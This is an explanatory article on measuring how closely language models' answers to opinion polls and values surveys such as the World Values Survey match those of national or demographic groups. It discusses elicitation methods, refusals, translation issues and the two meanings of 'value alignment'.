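# Scoring Language Models by Agreement with Opinion Polls and Values Surveys

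## What it means to score a model against a survey

A survey agreement score measures how closely a language model's answers to survey questions match those of a chosen group of people. This group, called the reference population, might be US adults, Jordanians, or people over 65. To compute the score, researchers take questions from an existing opinion poll or values survey, put them to the model, and compare its answers with the group's. Researchers have published many papers on such scores since 2023, and they often call a close match "alignment".

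One survey item illustrates the method. In the World Values Survey (WVS), which teams of social scientists have run in waves since 1981, respondents are given the statement that employers, when jobs are scarce, "should give priority to people of this country over immigrants". They choose one of five answers, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". King's College London's *UK attitudes to immigration* (2023) compares responses from 24 countries, using data from the seventh wave of the WVS (2017 to 2022) and the related European Values Survey. The share who agreed ranged from 11% in Sweden to 96% in Egypt, with 27% in Germany and 45% in the United States.

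### From the poll to the score

To score a model against a survey, researchers take people's answers to a survey question, put the question to the model, compare the answers, average the results over many questions, and report the average.

The human answers start as a count of how many people picked each option. The World Values Survey (2023) data files contain replies to the jobs statement from 1,528 people in Germany and 1,203 in Jordan.

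| Answer | Germany | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 6.9% | 76.2% |
| Agree | 20.2% | 17.0% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Disagree | 31.2% | 2.9% |
| Disagree strongly | 22.7% | 0.6% |
| Don't know or no answer | 1.3% | 0.1% |

These are shares of the people in the file, though researchers often weight the respondents first to correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the sample. Either way, each column is an answer distribution, the share of a population's answers that falls on each option. The method keeps the whole column instead of reducing it to "Germans disagree". The public data file that the AI company Anthropic released for one of the main studies has this form, with a question, its options, and a list of percentages for every country.

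Next the model has to answer. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, how likely that piece is to come next. It writes by picking a probable piece, adding it to the text and calculating again. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used these probabilities directly. The prompt (the text fed to the model) gave the survey question and the lettered options, followed by the beginning of a reply that broke off at an opening bracket, where a letter had to come next. The researchers could then read off the probability of each letter without having the model write anything.

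Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's answer probabilities are 2% for A ("agree strongly"), 10% for B, 30% for C, 30% for D and 8% for E ("disagree strongly"), with the remaining 20% spread over words that are not answers. Dropping those words and dividing each figure by 0.8 gives the model's answer distribution of 2.5%, 12.5%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 10%. Like the column for Germany, it has a percentage for each answer, but the percentages measure different things. The German 20.2% is a share of people who each gave one answer, while the model's 12.5% is roughly how often that one model would pick B if it were given the same prompt many times and only the letter answers were counted.

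Some studies ask models for a rating instead of using probabilities. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the same jobs statement in a list with others, told them to act as participants in a social value survey, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 without commentary. Any procedure that draws an answer or an answer distribution from a model is called elicitation.

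The third step is to compare the model's distribution of answers with the respondents'. The hypothetical model above has 15% of its probability on the two "agree" options, compared with 27% of respondents in Germany and 93% in Jordan, so it is much closer to Germany. Studies use different formulas to convert this closeness into a score, usually between 0 and 1, where 1 means the distributions are identical.

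One question gives little information about a model, so the researchers repeat the comparison with many questions and average the results into a single number for each pairing of a model with a population. Durmus and colleagues used 2,556 questions, 353 from the WVS and 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. Each question has equal weight, so the jobs statement counts as much as a question on whether the economic troubles of Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's own country.

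*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) calls the average closeness of two answer distributions their "alignment". When one distribution comes from a model given no hint about whom to imitate, the paper calls its alignment with a population the model's "representativeness" of that population. Representativeness in this sense is a descriptive property, like a sample's resemblance to the country it came from.

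### Default answers, steering and training on human feedback

A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt names no country, group or persona. Steering means prompting or training a model to answer as a named population would.

To steer a model towards a country's views, Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from that country, such as Turkey, would answer the question, then gave the question as before. They also translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, without naming any country, to test whether language alone would change the answers. Santurkar and colleagues steered models towards groups within the United States in three ways. The prompt contained either an earlier multiple-choice question, such as one on party affiliation, with the answer already filled in; a short biographical reply in free text; or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group,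 such as a Democrat.

A default score measures how closely a model's answers match a population's when the prompt doesn't ask it to imitate anyone, which is close to what happens when a user types a question into a chatbot without any introduction. A steered score measures how well the model reproduces a population's answers on request. A model that does well on one need not do well on the other. It may imitate populations well when asked but have default answers that fit hardly any country, or its default answers may fit Germany even though it imitates Jordan very badly.

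A model's defaults depend on its training, which for most chatbots has at least two stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, which produces a base model. In human-feedback training, people then compare or rate the model's replies, and the developers adjust the model to make the kinds of replies people preferred more probable. This adjustment affects replies well beyond the conversations the raters saw, and can shift the probabilities of A to E on the jobs statement even if no rater ever thought about immigration.

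For this reason Santurkar and colleagues included both kinds among the nine models they studied from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and five had gone through further training meant to bring them closer to what people want. Durmus and colleagues studied a single model, made by Anthropic. Its training text was mostly English, and the people who gave feedback were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Anthropic had also trained it on a short list of written principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, using a technique it calls Constitutional AI. So at least three groups influenced that model's answer to the jobs question: the people who wrote the training text, the people who gave feedback, and the people who wrote the principles. Santurkar and colleagues say they do not regard language models as having opinions of their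 own. They use "LM opinions" as shorthand for opinions that come from the people involved in making the model.

### Where the method came from

Most of the method comes from survey research. Finding out what a population thinks requires choosing topics that matter, wording questions so that people understand them the same way, and finding a representative sample. Santurkar and colleagues saw that studying models raises the same problems, which pollsters had already worked on for decades. Multiple-choice questions were also attractive because a program can score a letter far more easily than a paragraph.

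Researchers have compared language models with values surveys since at least 2022. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) fed value-laden texts from several countries to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Their analysis was qualitative. They noted where the output altered the values in the text, and used WVS data to judge whose values the altered version resembled. In the same month, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) tried a quantitative method in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*. They rewrote survey questions as sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ...", and measured how much more probable a model made "important" than "unimportant" as the missing word. They did this in 13 languages, each standing for one country, and checked whether the models ranked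 the countries as the surveys did. *Out of One, Many* (2022) had a more practical aim. It tested whether GPT-3, given the characteristics of real respondents, could simulate human samples, including their votes and their answers to closed questions.

Two studies from 2023 set the field's standard method, which is to compare whole answer distributions and not only averages or rankings. In March, Santurkar and colleagues published OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans, with separate answer distributions for 60 demographic groups. Their scores varied by model and by group. In June, Durmus and colleagues published GlobalOpinionQA, which has answer distributions for different countries instead of groups within one country. The model they tested also matched some populations more closely than others.

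Later studies use the same design with newer models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asks four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 101 WVS questions under 13 country conditions, including Egypt and Canada. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the European Social Survey, with respondents from 29 European countries and Israel, and groups them by social background as well as nationality. Both papers have "value alignment" in their full titles.

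### Two meanings of "value alignment"

The phrase "value alignment" is older than the practice of scoring models against surveys, and it has more than one meaning. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that people commonly describe value alignment as the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. This description doesn't define "values", and according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), the literature often doesn't either. The philosopher Iason Gabriel similarly remarks in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that "value" can serve as a placeholder for many things. Two of the meanings he distinguishes matter for survey scores: the ideals that members of a culture share about what is good or bad, and facts about what is good or bad.

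If values are shared ideals, value alignment is agreement with what people value, which we can find out by asking them. A model that puts 93% of its probability on the two "agree" options is to that extent aligned with Jordan on the jobs statement. If values are facts about the good, value alignment is agreement with what is good or right. The model is then aligned if its answer is correct, meaning that the answer is true or the judgement it expresses is justified, regardless of who holds it. People who argue about whether employers ought to favour citizens appeal to what a state owes its members, what fairness towards newcomers requires, and who gets hurt.

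Philosophers distinguish descriptive ethics, which records the norms and values people hold, from normative ethics, which tries to establish which are justified. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, give the World Values Survey (WVS) as their example of descriptive ethics. They also reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 did not define their moral terms. Several researchers who use the WVS do distinguish descriptive from normative questions. Arora and colleagues separate values, which are beliefs a group holds, from morals, which involve judging right and wrong. Johnson and colleagues place WVS data on the "is" side of David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024), which reuses Arora and colleagues' fill-in sentences, describes its subject as descriptive ethics.

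The same distinction applies to ways of building a system. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) call alignment "mimetic" when a machine imitates human activity, in which they explicitly include survey results, and "anchored" when designers tie its behaviour to a norm such as honesty. A machine anchored to honesty would be honest, whereas a mimetic one would be only as honest as the average person.

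A model can match a population's answers and still be wrong. Kim and colleagues mention that in 1838 the delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote. If the delegates are the reference population and the motion is a survey question, the answer distribution is 63% in favour and 37% against. A model that assigns those same probabilities to the two answers matches the delegates perfectly, but it gives an unjust answer nearly two times out of three. If it instead put all its probability on the answer opposing the motion, it would always be right but would match the delegates badly. It would have been both right and a perfect match if the delegates had unanimously rejected the motion. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes how a system today can reflect majority values and still place heavy burdens on minorities, while one that resists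 a widespread prejudice may be criticised for failing to represent human values.

The meanings are easy to confuse. As Gabriel points out, nobody can align a machine with value itself, so even someone who wants a model to do what is right has to work from somebody's beliefs about what is right. Surveys are a rich record of such beliefs.

The researchers who introduced the method were careful to explain what its scores mean. Santurkar and colleagues use "alignment" to mean agreement in opinions and preferences. They note that the result always depends on whom the model is compared with, and that a higher score may be undesirable, for instance where the group's views are racist. They offer their dataset as a probe and advise against optimizing for it indiscriminately. Durmus and colleagues write that they aim to measure whether models over- or under-represent certain perspectives, not to prescribe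 how models should reflect human values. But a reader who sees "alignment" in a title or a table of scores without these explanations has to guess whether it means agreement with what people value or with what is right. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns against conflating high representativeness scores with genuine alignment.

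## What the survey answers used as the standard represent

A survey agreement score compares a model with people, so its meaning depends on who answered the survey, which questions they answered and when. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* notes that most studies draw on the same few surveys. Social scientists designed those surveys to compare people with each other, and Durmus and colleagues warn that their validity for language models is limited.

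### Who answers the surveys

The questions in OpinionQA come from Pew's American Trends Panel, a group of US adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. The panel represents everyone aged 18 or over living in the United States outside institutions such as prisons, and Pew has recruited new members about once a year since 2014 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In some years Pew recruits extra people from groups that would otherwise have too few members to describe reliably, including Hispanic adults in 2019, Black adults in 2022 and Asian adults in 2023. Pew then weights the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

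Pew Research Center (2026) used this panel for a survey about memories of the September 11 attacks. Nearly all of the 5,166 respondents took part online, and they answered in English or Spanish. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, but the cumulative response rate, which accounts for people who declined to join the panel or later left it, was only 3%. The margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled. Weighting can match a panel to the country on characteristics such as age and education, but it can't correct for differences in outlook between people who answer and otherwise similar people who don't. People willing to fill in questionnaires for years might, for instance, be more trusting than their neighbours.

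Most of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. Pew Research Center adjusts the samples in its telephone and face-to-face surveys abroad to match official statistics on gender, age and education. In its notes on the 2025 round, Pew Research Center (2025) warns that question wording and practical difficulties can cause error or bias beyond sampling error.

Wave 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS) covers 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science data archive. The organisers set a target of 1,200 respondents for countries with more than two million people, 1,000 for smaller ones and at least 1,500 for large and diverse ones such as China and Brazil. These are effective sample sizes, meaning that each sample should be as precise as a simple random sample of that size.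 The survey includes anyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship. Immigrants can therefore be among those who said whether employers should favour people of the country over immigrants.

The European Values Study shares a core of questions with the WVS, and researchers merge the two into the Integrated Values Surveys. The merged data are the basis of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes computed from ten survey questions. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. To place OpenAI's models on the map, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt it from 393,536 sets of answers collected in 112 countries and territories between 2005 and 2022. They left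 out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, applied a stricter rule about missing data and kept only 88 countries.

The European Social Survey covers people aged 15 and over, and its eleventh round, from 2023 and 2024, has 50,116 respondents. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* scores ten commercial models against the survey. It weights the answers to correct for non-response within each country but does not weight countries by population, so that the largest ones don't drive the results.

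### Translation, interviewers and meaning

The WVS organisers provided their questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. National teams had to translate it into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population, and each translation went through several checks before interviewing began. People whose language falls below that threshold may have to answer in a second language, and in a country with many small languages they could be a large part of the population.

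In most countries, interviewers asked the questions in person. Respondents in Canada and the Netherlands answered online, those in Australia online or by post, and those in the United States online or by telephone. People tend to give answers that make a good impression, and this social desirability bias is usually stronger in front of an interviewer than on a screen. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, a Jordanian facing an interviewer has more reason to give the respectable answer than a Canadian alone at a computer. Some of the gap between the two countries on that question may therefore come from the interview setting, but the published percentages don't show how much.

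Even a faithfully translated question may not measure the same thing in every country. Methodologists check for this by testing measurement invariance. Configural invariance means that the same questions go together in every country, so that answers on abortion and divorce, for example, reflect one underlying attitude everywhere. Metric invariance also requires that a given change in the underlying attitude shift each answer by the same amount in every country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites Alemán and Woods (2016), who warn that the value scales built from the WVS lack both properties outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Other researchers have found better results for a set of 21 questions in the European Social Survey, each of which describes a fictional person and asks how similar the respondent is to that person.

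If Alemán and Woods are right, distances on the cultural map are most trustworthy among rich democracies and least trustworthy between those democracies and countries such as Jordan. A study of whether models lean towards the West depends on these least trustworthy distances. Durmus and colleagues avoid the combined axes by scoring each question separately, but they still have to assume that a word like "justifiable" means the same to an Arabic-speaking respondent as it does to a model reading English.

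### What the ten questions are about

The ten items behind the cultural map require very different kinds of answers, though people often describe them together as measuring values. The wording below follows Tao and colleagues' prompts.

| Item | What the respondent states | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | How happy they are, all things together | A feeling |
| National pride | How proud they are of their nationality | A feeling that presupposes a nationality |
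| Importance of God | How important God is in their life | A report on their own life |
| Petition signing | Whether they have signed one, might do so, or never would | A past action or an intention |
| Trust in people | Whether most people can be trusted or one must be very careful | An empirical belief |
| Homosexuality | How justifiable it is, from 1 to 10 | A moral judgement |
| Abortion | How justifiable it is, from 1 to 10 | A moral judgement |
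| Respect for authority | Whether more of it would be good or bad, or they don't mind | A value judgement that depends partly on a forecast |
| Post-materialist index | Which two of four aims matter most for the country: order, a greater say for the people, fighting rising prices, free speech | A political priority |
| Autonomy index | Which of eleven qualities, up to five, are especially important for children to learn at home | A judgement about upbringing |

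The first four items concern the respondent's own life. A model has no nationality and no history of signing petitions, and whether it can be happy is disputed. If its answer on happiness matches that of most Finns, it may be able to predict what Finns say, or much of its training text may have come from people who describe their lives in a similar way. The match does not show that the model shares with Finns anything ordinarily called a value. Tao and colleagues deal with the problem by telling the model that it is "an average human being". To answer the question about national pride, the model must then make up a nationality for that person.

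The answers to some other WVS questions are a record of hardship. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) asks ten models, among other questions, how often the respondent's family has gone without enough food, or without medicine they needed, in the past twelve months. Agreement with Peruvians on the food question could show that a model knows how common hunger is in Peru, but it is hard to see what else it could show.

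Trust in people is different because how often strangers behave honestly is a question of fact. A model that matches a population's answers expresses the same belief, which may be false. The belief may also be true in one place and false in another, since respondents presumably have the people around them in mind. Two countries with opposite answers could therefore both be right, but if a model's prompt names no place, there are no particular strangers against whom to check its answer. The same applies to the WVS questions on how many local officials, business executives or journalists are involved in corruption.

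On homosexuality and abortion, a model can at least express the same kind of judgement as the respondent. Agreement then means giving the same judgement, or dividing its probability among the possible judgements in the same proportions as the population. But the scale does not record people's reasons. A 5 could come from someone who thinks abortion is justified in about half of all cases, someone who is undecided, or someone who would rather not say.

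Answers to the remaining three items can reflect people's circumstances as well as their values. A person who puts "fighting rising prices" first may care less about free speech, or may live where food has become unaffordable. Someone who wants more respect for authority may value obedience, or may live in a town where drivers often run red lights. A model could give the same answer as a population without sharing either the value or the situation behind it.

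To make the cultural map, researchers standardise the ten answers and compute two weighted sums from them, which together capture 39% of the variation in the data. A model can therefore move closer to a country on the map by changing its answer about its own happiness, even if its moral judgements stay the same. Some models cannot be placed on the map because they refuse to answer some of the items. When Nguyen and Ahmad put the ten items to twelve models, Llama3.1-8B refused the items on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt they tried, and AceGPT-7B, a model aimed at Arabic speakers, refused the item on national pride.

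### A country as the reference population

Most studies take a country as the reference population, but people in a country disagree. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 42% of Russians in Durmus and colleagues' data said it was, and about 31% said it was unacceptable. An answer distribution preserves this split, but the cultural map loses it by averaging all of a country's respondents into one point. If half of a country rates abortion at 1 and the other half at 10, the average is 5.5, the same as in a country where everybody is close to the middle. Durmus and colleagues call their pooling of answers within a country a simplifying assumption and say it is unclear how to handle dissent.

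Social scientists also disagree about how much nationality shapes values, as *People Are Not Just Their Countries* describes. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) argue that nations are powerful cultural units that affect values more than demographic differences within a country or a religion shared across borders.

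Cultural Consensus Theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder set out in 1986, is a method from cultural anthropology for examining whether a group shares a set of answers. Suppose a researcher asks villagers which illnesses are contagious and has no answer key. If the villagers draw on shared knowledge, the researcher can infer that knowledge from the pattern of agreement among them, and those who agree most with the others are probably the best informed.

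The calculation correlates each respondent's answers with everyone else's, then extracts the single factor that best explains the correlations. The strength of the consensus is the share of variation that this factor explains, λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N), where the λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix for N respondents, from largest to smallest. Each person's weight on the factor is their "competence", and the consensus answer to a question is the average of all answers, weighted by competence.

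Pothugunta and Lalor applied this method to 146 questions from wave 7 of the WVS, covering twelve subject areas, in ten countries. Five of the countries have little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany) and five have a lot (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). For each country they computed one consensus from the human respondents and another from 60 sets of model answers, produced by giving ten models six prompts each that named the country.

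The models' consensus answers matched people's much more often on some subjects than on others. On religious values, they matched for every question in the diverse countries and for 80% in the others. On migration, they matched for 25% and 65%. Which group had the stronger consensus also varied by subject. On corruption, the main factor explained 23 percentage points more of the variation among models than among people in the diverse countries, and 12 points more in the others, so the models were more uniform than the people they were imitating. On ethical values and norms, people had the stronger consensus, by 10 and 22 points.

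These results compare people with models and are averages over groups of five countries, so they do not show whether Malaysians, for example, share one set of answers about migration. The measure of consensus is also ambiguous, because a high figure can mean that people agree or that they are polarised. A country divided into two camps that answer in opposite ways would produce a strong single factor, with one camp at each end. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence ignores whether a person's weight is positive or negative, so members of both camps would count as competent.

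Pothugunta and Lalor say that a higher "competence" score means closer agreement with the majority pattern and should not be taken as better cultural knowledge. A villager who is alone in thinking that malaria spreads by touch is probably wrong, but a Peruvian who disagrees with most other Peruvians about abortion may know exactly what the majority thinks and why.

The survey answers also come from a particular period. Interviews for wave 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS) began in 2017 and overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic. The final update came in April 2024, with data from India collected in 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* announcement. The next WVS wave began in January 2024 and is planned to finish in 2026. Fieldwork for the European Values Study's 2026 survey started in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026* outline. In the meantime,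 researchers who score a 2026 model against wave 7 are using some answers that are nine years old.

The standard can be even older on the cultural map, because Tao and colleagues averaged each country's results over all its surveys since 2005. A country whose views have changed is therefore placed between its earlier and later positions. The WVS has also been public for so long that models have probably been trained on both its questions and its results, which *People Are Not Just Their Countries* gives as a reason for preferring the European Social Survey. Some of the models' agreement with the WVS could be recall of those results.

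### What people value and what they think others value

The surveys mostly record respondents' own opinions. A prompt such as "How would someone from Turkey answer?" calls for an estimate of other people's answers, and such estimates can be wrong even when Turks make them. In some country, 60% of people might privately accept divorce while most believe their neighbours disapprove. A model that has learned the country's reputation for disapproving of divorce would score badly against a survey of personal opinions but well against a survey of what people believe their neighbours think.

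In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked participants both for their own views and for what they believed their community expects. The resulting dataset, Re3Culture, appeared in October 2026 and covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 in each. The researchers selected people with long experience of the community and a range of ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups, but did not claim that the sample exactly matched the national population. Participants filled in two standard values questionnaires. They also chose realistic situations that they considered important and distinctive in their culture, ranked the values at stake in each, and wrote a response. They did all of this twice, once from each perspective.

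The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. Yao and colleagues suggest that perceived expectations may favour the most visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in personal values. They also had language models simulate members of the four communities. In nearly every culture, the simulated answers were closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal values. One would expect this if models learn a culture largely from general descriptions of it.

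Re3Culture also provides evidence on whether a country is a suitable unit. On one of the questionnaires, which measures ten basic values, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, not much less than the 0.354 between cultures. All four communities are in Asia, however, so the gap between cultures might be larger in a sample that included, say, Sweden and Egypt.

Yao and colleagues tested whether a person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The answers predicted the ranking correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities depended on the subject. On average, participants put conformity above self-direction in questions of law and social justice, but put self-direction far above conformity in choices about their own lives. Measurement error may explain some of the weak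 prediction, because a language model had to translate the values people named into the questionnaire's ten categories. Even so, this low rate casts doubt on whether a model that matches a population's questionnaire answers would also weigh values as that population does when a user brings it a real problem.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, June 2026) separated personal choices from perceived norms. The study recruited 200 people online in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and obtained 4,098 valid judgements on 63 scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with somebody's preference. A guest at a dinner in India, for instance, might want to start eating while the food is hot, although custom is to wait for the host. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate.

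Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow the preference themselves than to call doing so appropriate. The difference was small in Britain and reversed in the United States and South Africa, where participants reported following custom more often than they thought appropriateness required. The differences were modest overall, and the national figures are rough because there were only 200 participants across the five countries. Still, they suggest that no single correction would turn perceived norms into personal choices, because the direction of the gap varies by country.

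Participants agreed with one another least when a scenario took place in their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this with earlier psychological research, which found that people see more variety within their own group than in others and understand unfamiliar cultures through simpler schemas. If that explanation is right, a country's customs look more settled to outsiders than to the people who live there, and a model that learned those customs from outsiders' accounts would tend to understate how much residents disagree about them.

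The researchers also tested six models, most of them small, on the scenarios. Several often chose the same option as the human majority, but they were poor at identifying which scenarios divided people. GPT-5.4-mini did best at this, with a correlation of only 0.24 between its uncertainty and the participants'.

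## How a model is made to answer a survey question

A language model's answers to a survey depend on how researchers obtain them, just as people's answers depend partly on the interviewer, the translation and the wording. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for giving questionnaires to models, groups the methods into three families. Researchers can read off the probabilities of the answer options, make the model write one of the options, or let it reply freely and classify the reply afterwards.

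### Probabilities, samples and majority answers

Reading off the letters' probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% takes only one query per question. This assumes that the model would begin its answer with a letter, but a chat model may begin with "Sure" or "As an AI" instead. Suppose A has 3% of the probability, B has 1%, and the rest lies on such openings. Rescaling gives 75% for A and 25% for B, which looks like a clear opinion, although the model would have begun with either letter only 4% of the time. Companies may also restrict access to the probabilities. OpenAI's interface returns them only for the 20 most likely tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), so some options may have no figure.

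Researchers can instead have the model write its answer many times and count the results. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, collected 50 answers per question. The results depend on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks words in proportion to their probabilities, while at 0 it always picks the most likely word, so all 50 answers would be much the same. Anyone who compares these counts with a poll has to assume that repeated answers from one model can fairly be compared to single answers from many people, and that the chosen temperature is the right one.

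A model can also state a whole distribution in words, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%", which is called a verbalized distribution. This changes the task from answering the question to estimating how a group would answer it, which a model could do well without being inclined to give those answers itself. The method is therefore better suited to steering than to studying default answers.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that most studies prompt models for categorical answers. Some studies keep only the most common answer. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 World Values Survey (WVS) questions to models in eight different prompts and used the majority answer. The eight prompts did not all produce the same answer on 56.3% of the questions, and fewer than four of them produced the majority answer on 45 questions. *People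 Are Not Just Their Countries* also uses majority answers. This method treats the other answers as noise. A model that agrees with a statement under five prompts and disagrees under three gets the same result as one that agrees every time, and that single answer cannot resemble the split answers of a divided country.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can ask other models to do the same, on the assumption that a considered answer represents the model better than an immediate one. Reasoning first can change the answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had five models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. When one letter stressed the long term and the other the short term, asking for reasons first shifted the ratings by 0.77 on the study's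 measure of effect size, while switching from comparing the two letters to rating each separately shifted them by only 0.05.

Reasoning doesn't reliably bring models' answers closer to people's. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million simulated answers to political surveys with ten models and eight elicitation methods, and found no consistent improvement from reasoning. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the answers of human groups in 20 datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.80 out of 100 without reasoning and 39.46 with it. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step deliberation poorly imitates the quick judgements people make.

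Both studies asked models to imitate people. When the aim is to describe a chatbot's default answers, researchers shouldn't decide whether to allow reasoning by checking which answers are closer to people's. If a chatbot always reasons before it replies, its users get reasoned answers, so those are the ones to study, even if they agree less with the reference population.

### Refusals

Models decline to answer some questions, and researchers must decide how to handle these refusals. Santurkar and colleagues left the option "Refused" out of their models' answer distributions and reported that refusals were rare. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) read the full replies of six chat models to 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. They found that Llama2-7b-Chat refused 51.4% of the time, while the largest Llama 2 model refused less than 10%.

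Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each query until the model gave a valid letter. They also tried GPT-4 but left it out because valid letters were hard to obtain. Repeating the query treats a refusal as a failed measurement, so a model that declines nine times out of ten and otherwise picks "agree" counts as agreeing every time. Counting refusals as answers also has a drawback. A person who won't answer a question about abortion has some reason for it, whereas a model's refusal often reflects a developer's decision about which subjects are sensitive.

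Refusals also aren't random. The ten commercial models in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* tend to refuse similar questions. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the questions that best separate countries on the cultural map, such as those on homosexuality and abortion, are also the ones models are most likely to refuse, so dropping refused questions removes much of what the map is meant to show.

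Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers less consistent. The Arabic-oriented model AceGPT-7B sometimes refused to say how important God is, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked all their models about "the role of God" instead. Of the ten items, this one got the least consistent answers. When they went back to the original wording, it became the sixth least consistent, and the item on abortion became the least consistent.

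### Multiple choice and free text

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the most likely letter matched the option chosen in the model's written reply. They trained a classifier that identified the chosen option with 99% accuracy, and showed each question ten times with the options in different orders. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the letter and the reply did not match 66.2% of the time. The mismatch rate fell as the models in that family got larger, to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but not all of it.

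Wang and colleagues tested a prompt from OpinionQA that shows the model an example of the required format, with placeholders instead of a real question. In the version they tried first, the example ended with "Answer: C". After this prompt, C was the most likely letter for the largest Llama 2 model about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction to start with a single letter. The model's written replies were spread more evenly over the options, so a researcher who looked only at the probabilities would have mistaken the example's influence for the model's opinion.

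Writing out a choice from a list still differs from answering in free text. Somebody who asks a chatbot about immigration rarely supplies five options, and the reply may describe several positions without choosing any. Ahnert and colleagues cite Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that instructions about the answer format, or to "take a clear stance", change which option a model picks. A multiple-choice score predicts ordinary replies only if the option a model picks under such instructions has the same slant as its prose, and these findings give little reason to assume it does. However, the models Wang and colleagues tested are old, and letters and written choices matched better in the larger ones, which suggests that the two may now agree more often.

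### The census study

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) makes the most far-reaching criticism of reading letter probabilities. The study was later expanded and now covers 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. It uses 25 multiple-choice questions about topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey. The human answers come from a public file on about 3.2 million people.

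The study measures how evenly answers are spread with normalized entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

Here n is the number of options and each p is the share of answers that chose one option. H is 0 if every answer falls on the same option and 1 if all options are equally common. Among people who responded to the WVS statement about giving citizens priority for jobs, H is 0.95 in Germany and 0.47 in Jordan.

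In the census, how evenly answers are spread across the options depends heavily on the question. People divide almost equally by sex, but most answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. Any one model's answers were spread about as evenly on one of these questions as on the other. The spread varied more with the size of the model than with the question, and smaller models tended to put most of their probability on one answer letter.

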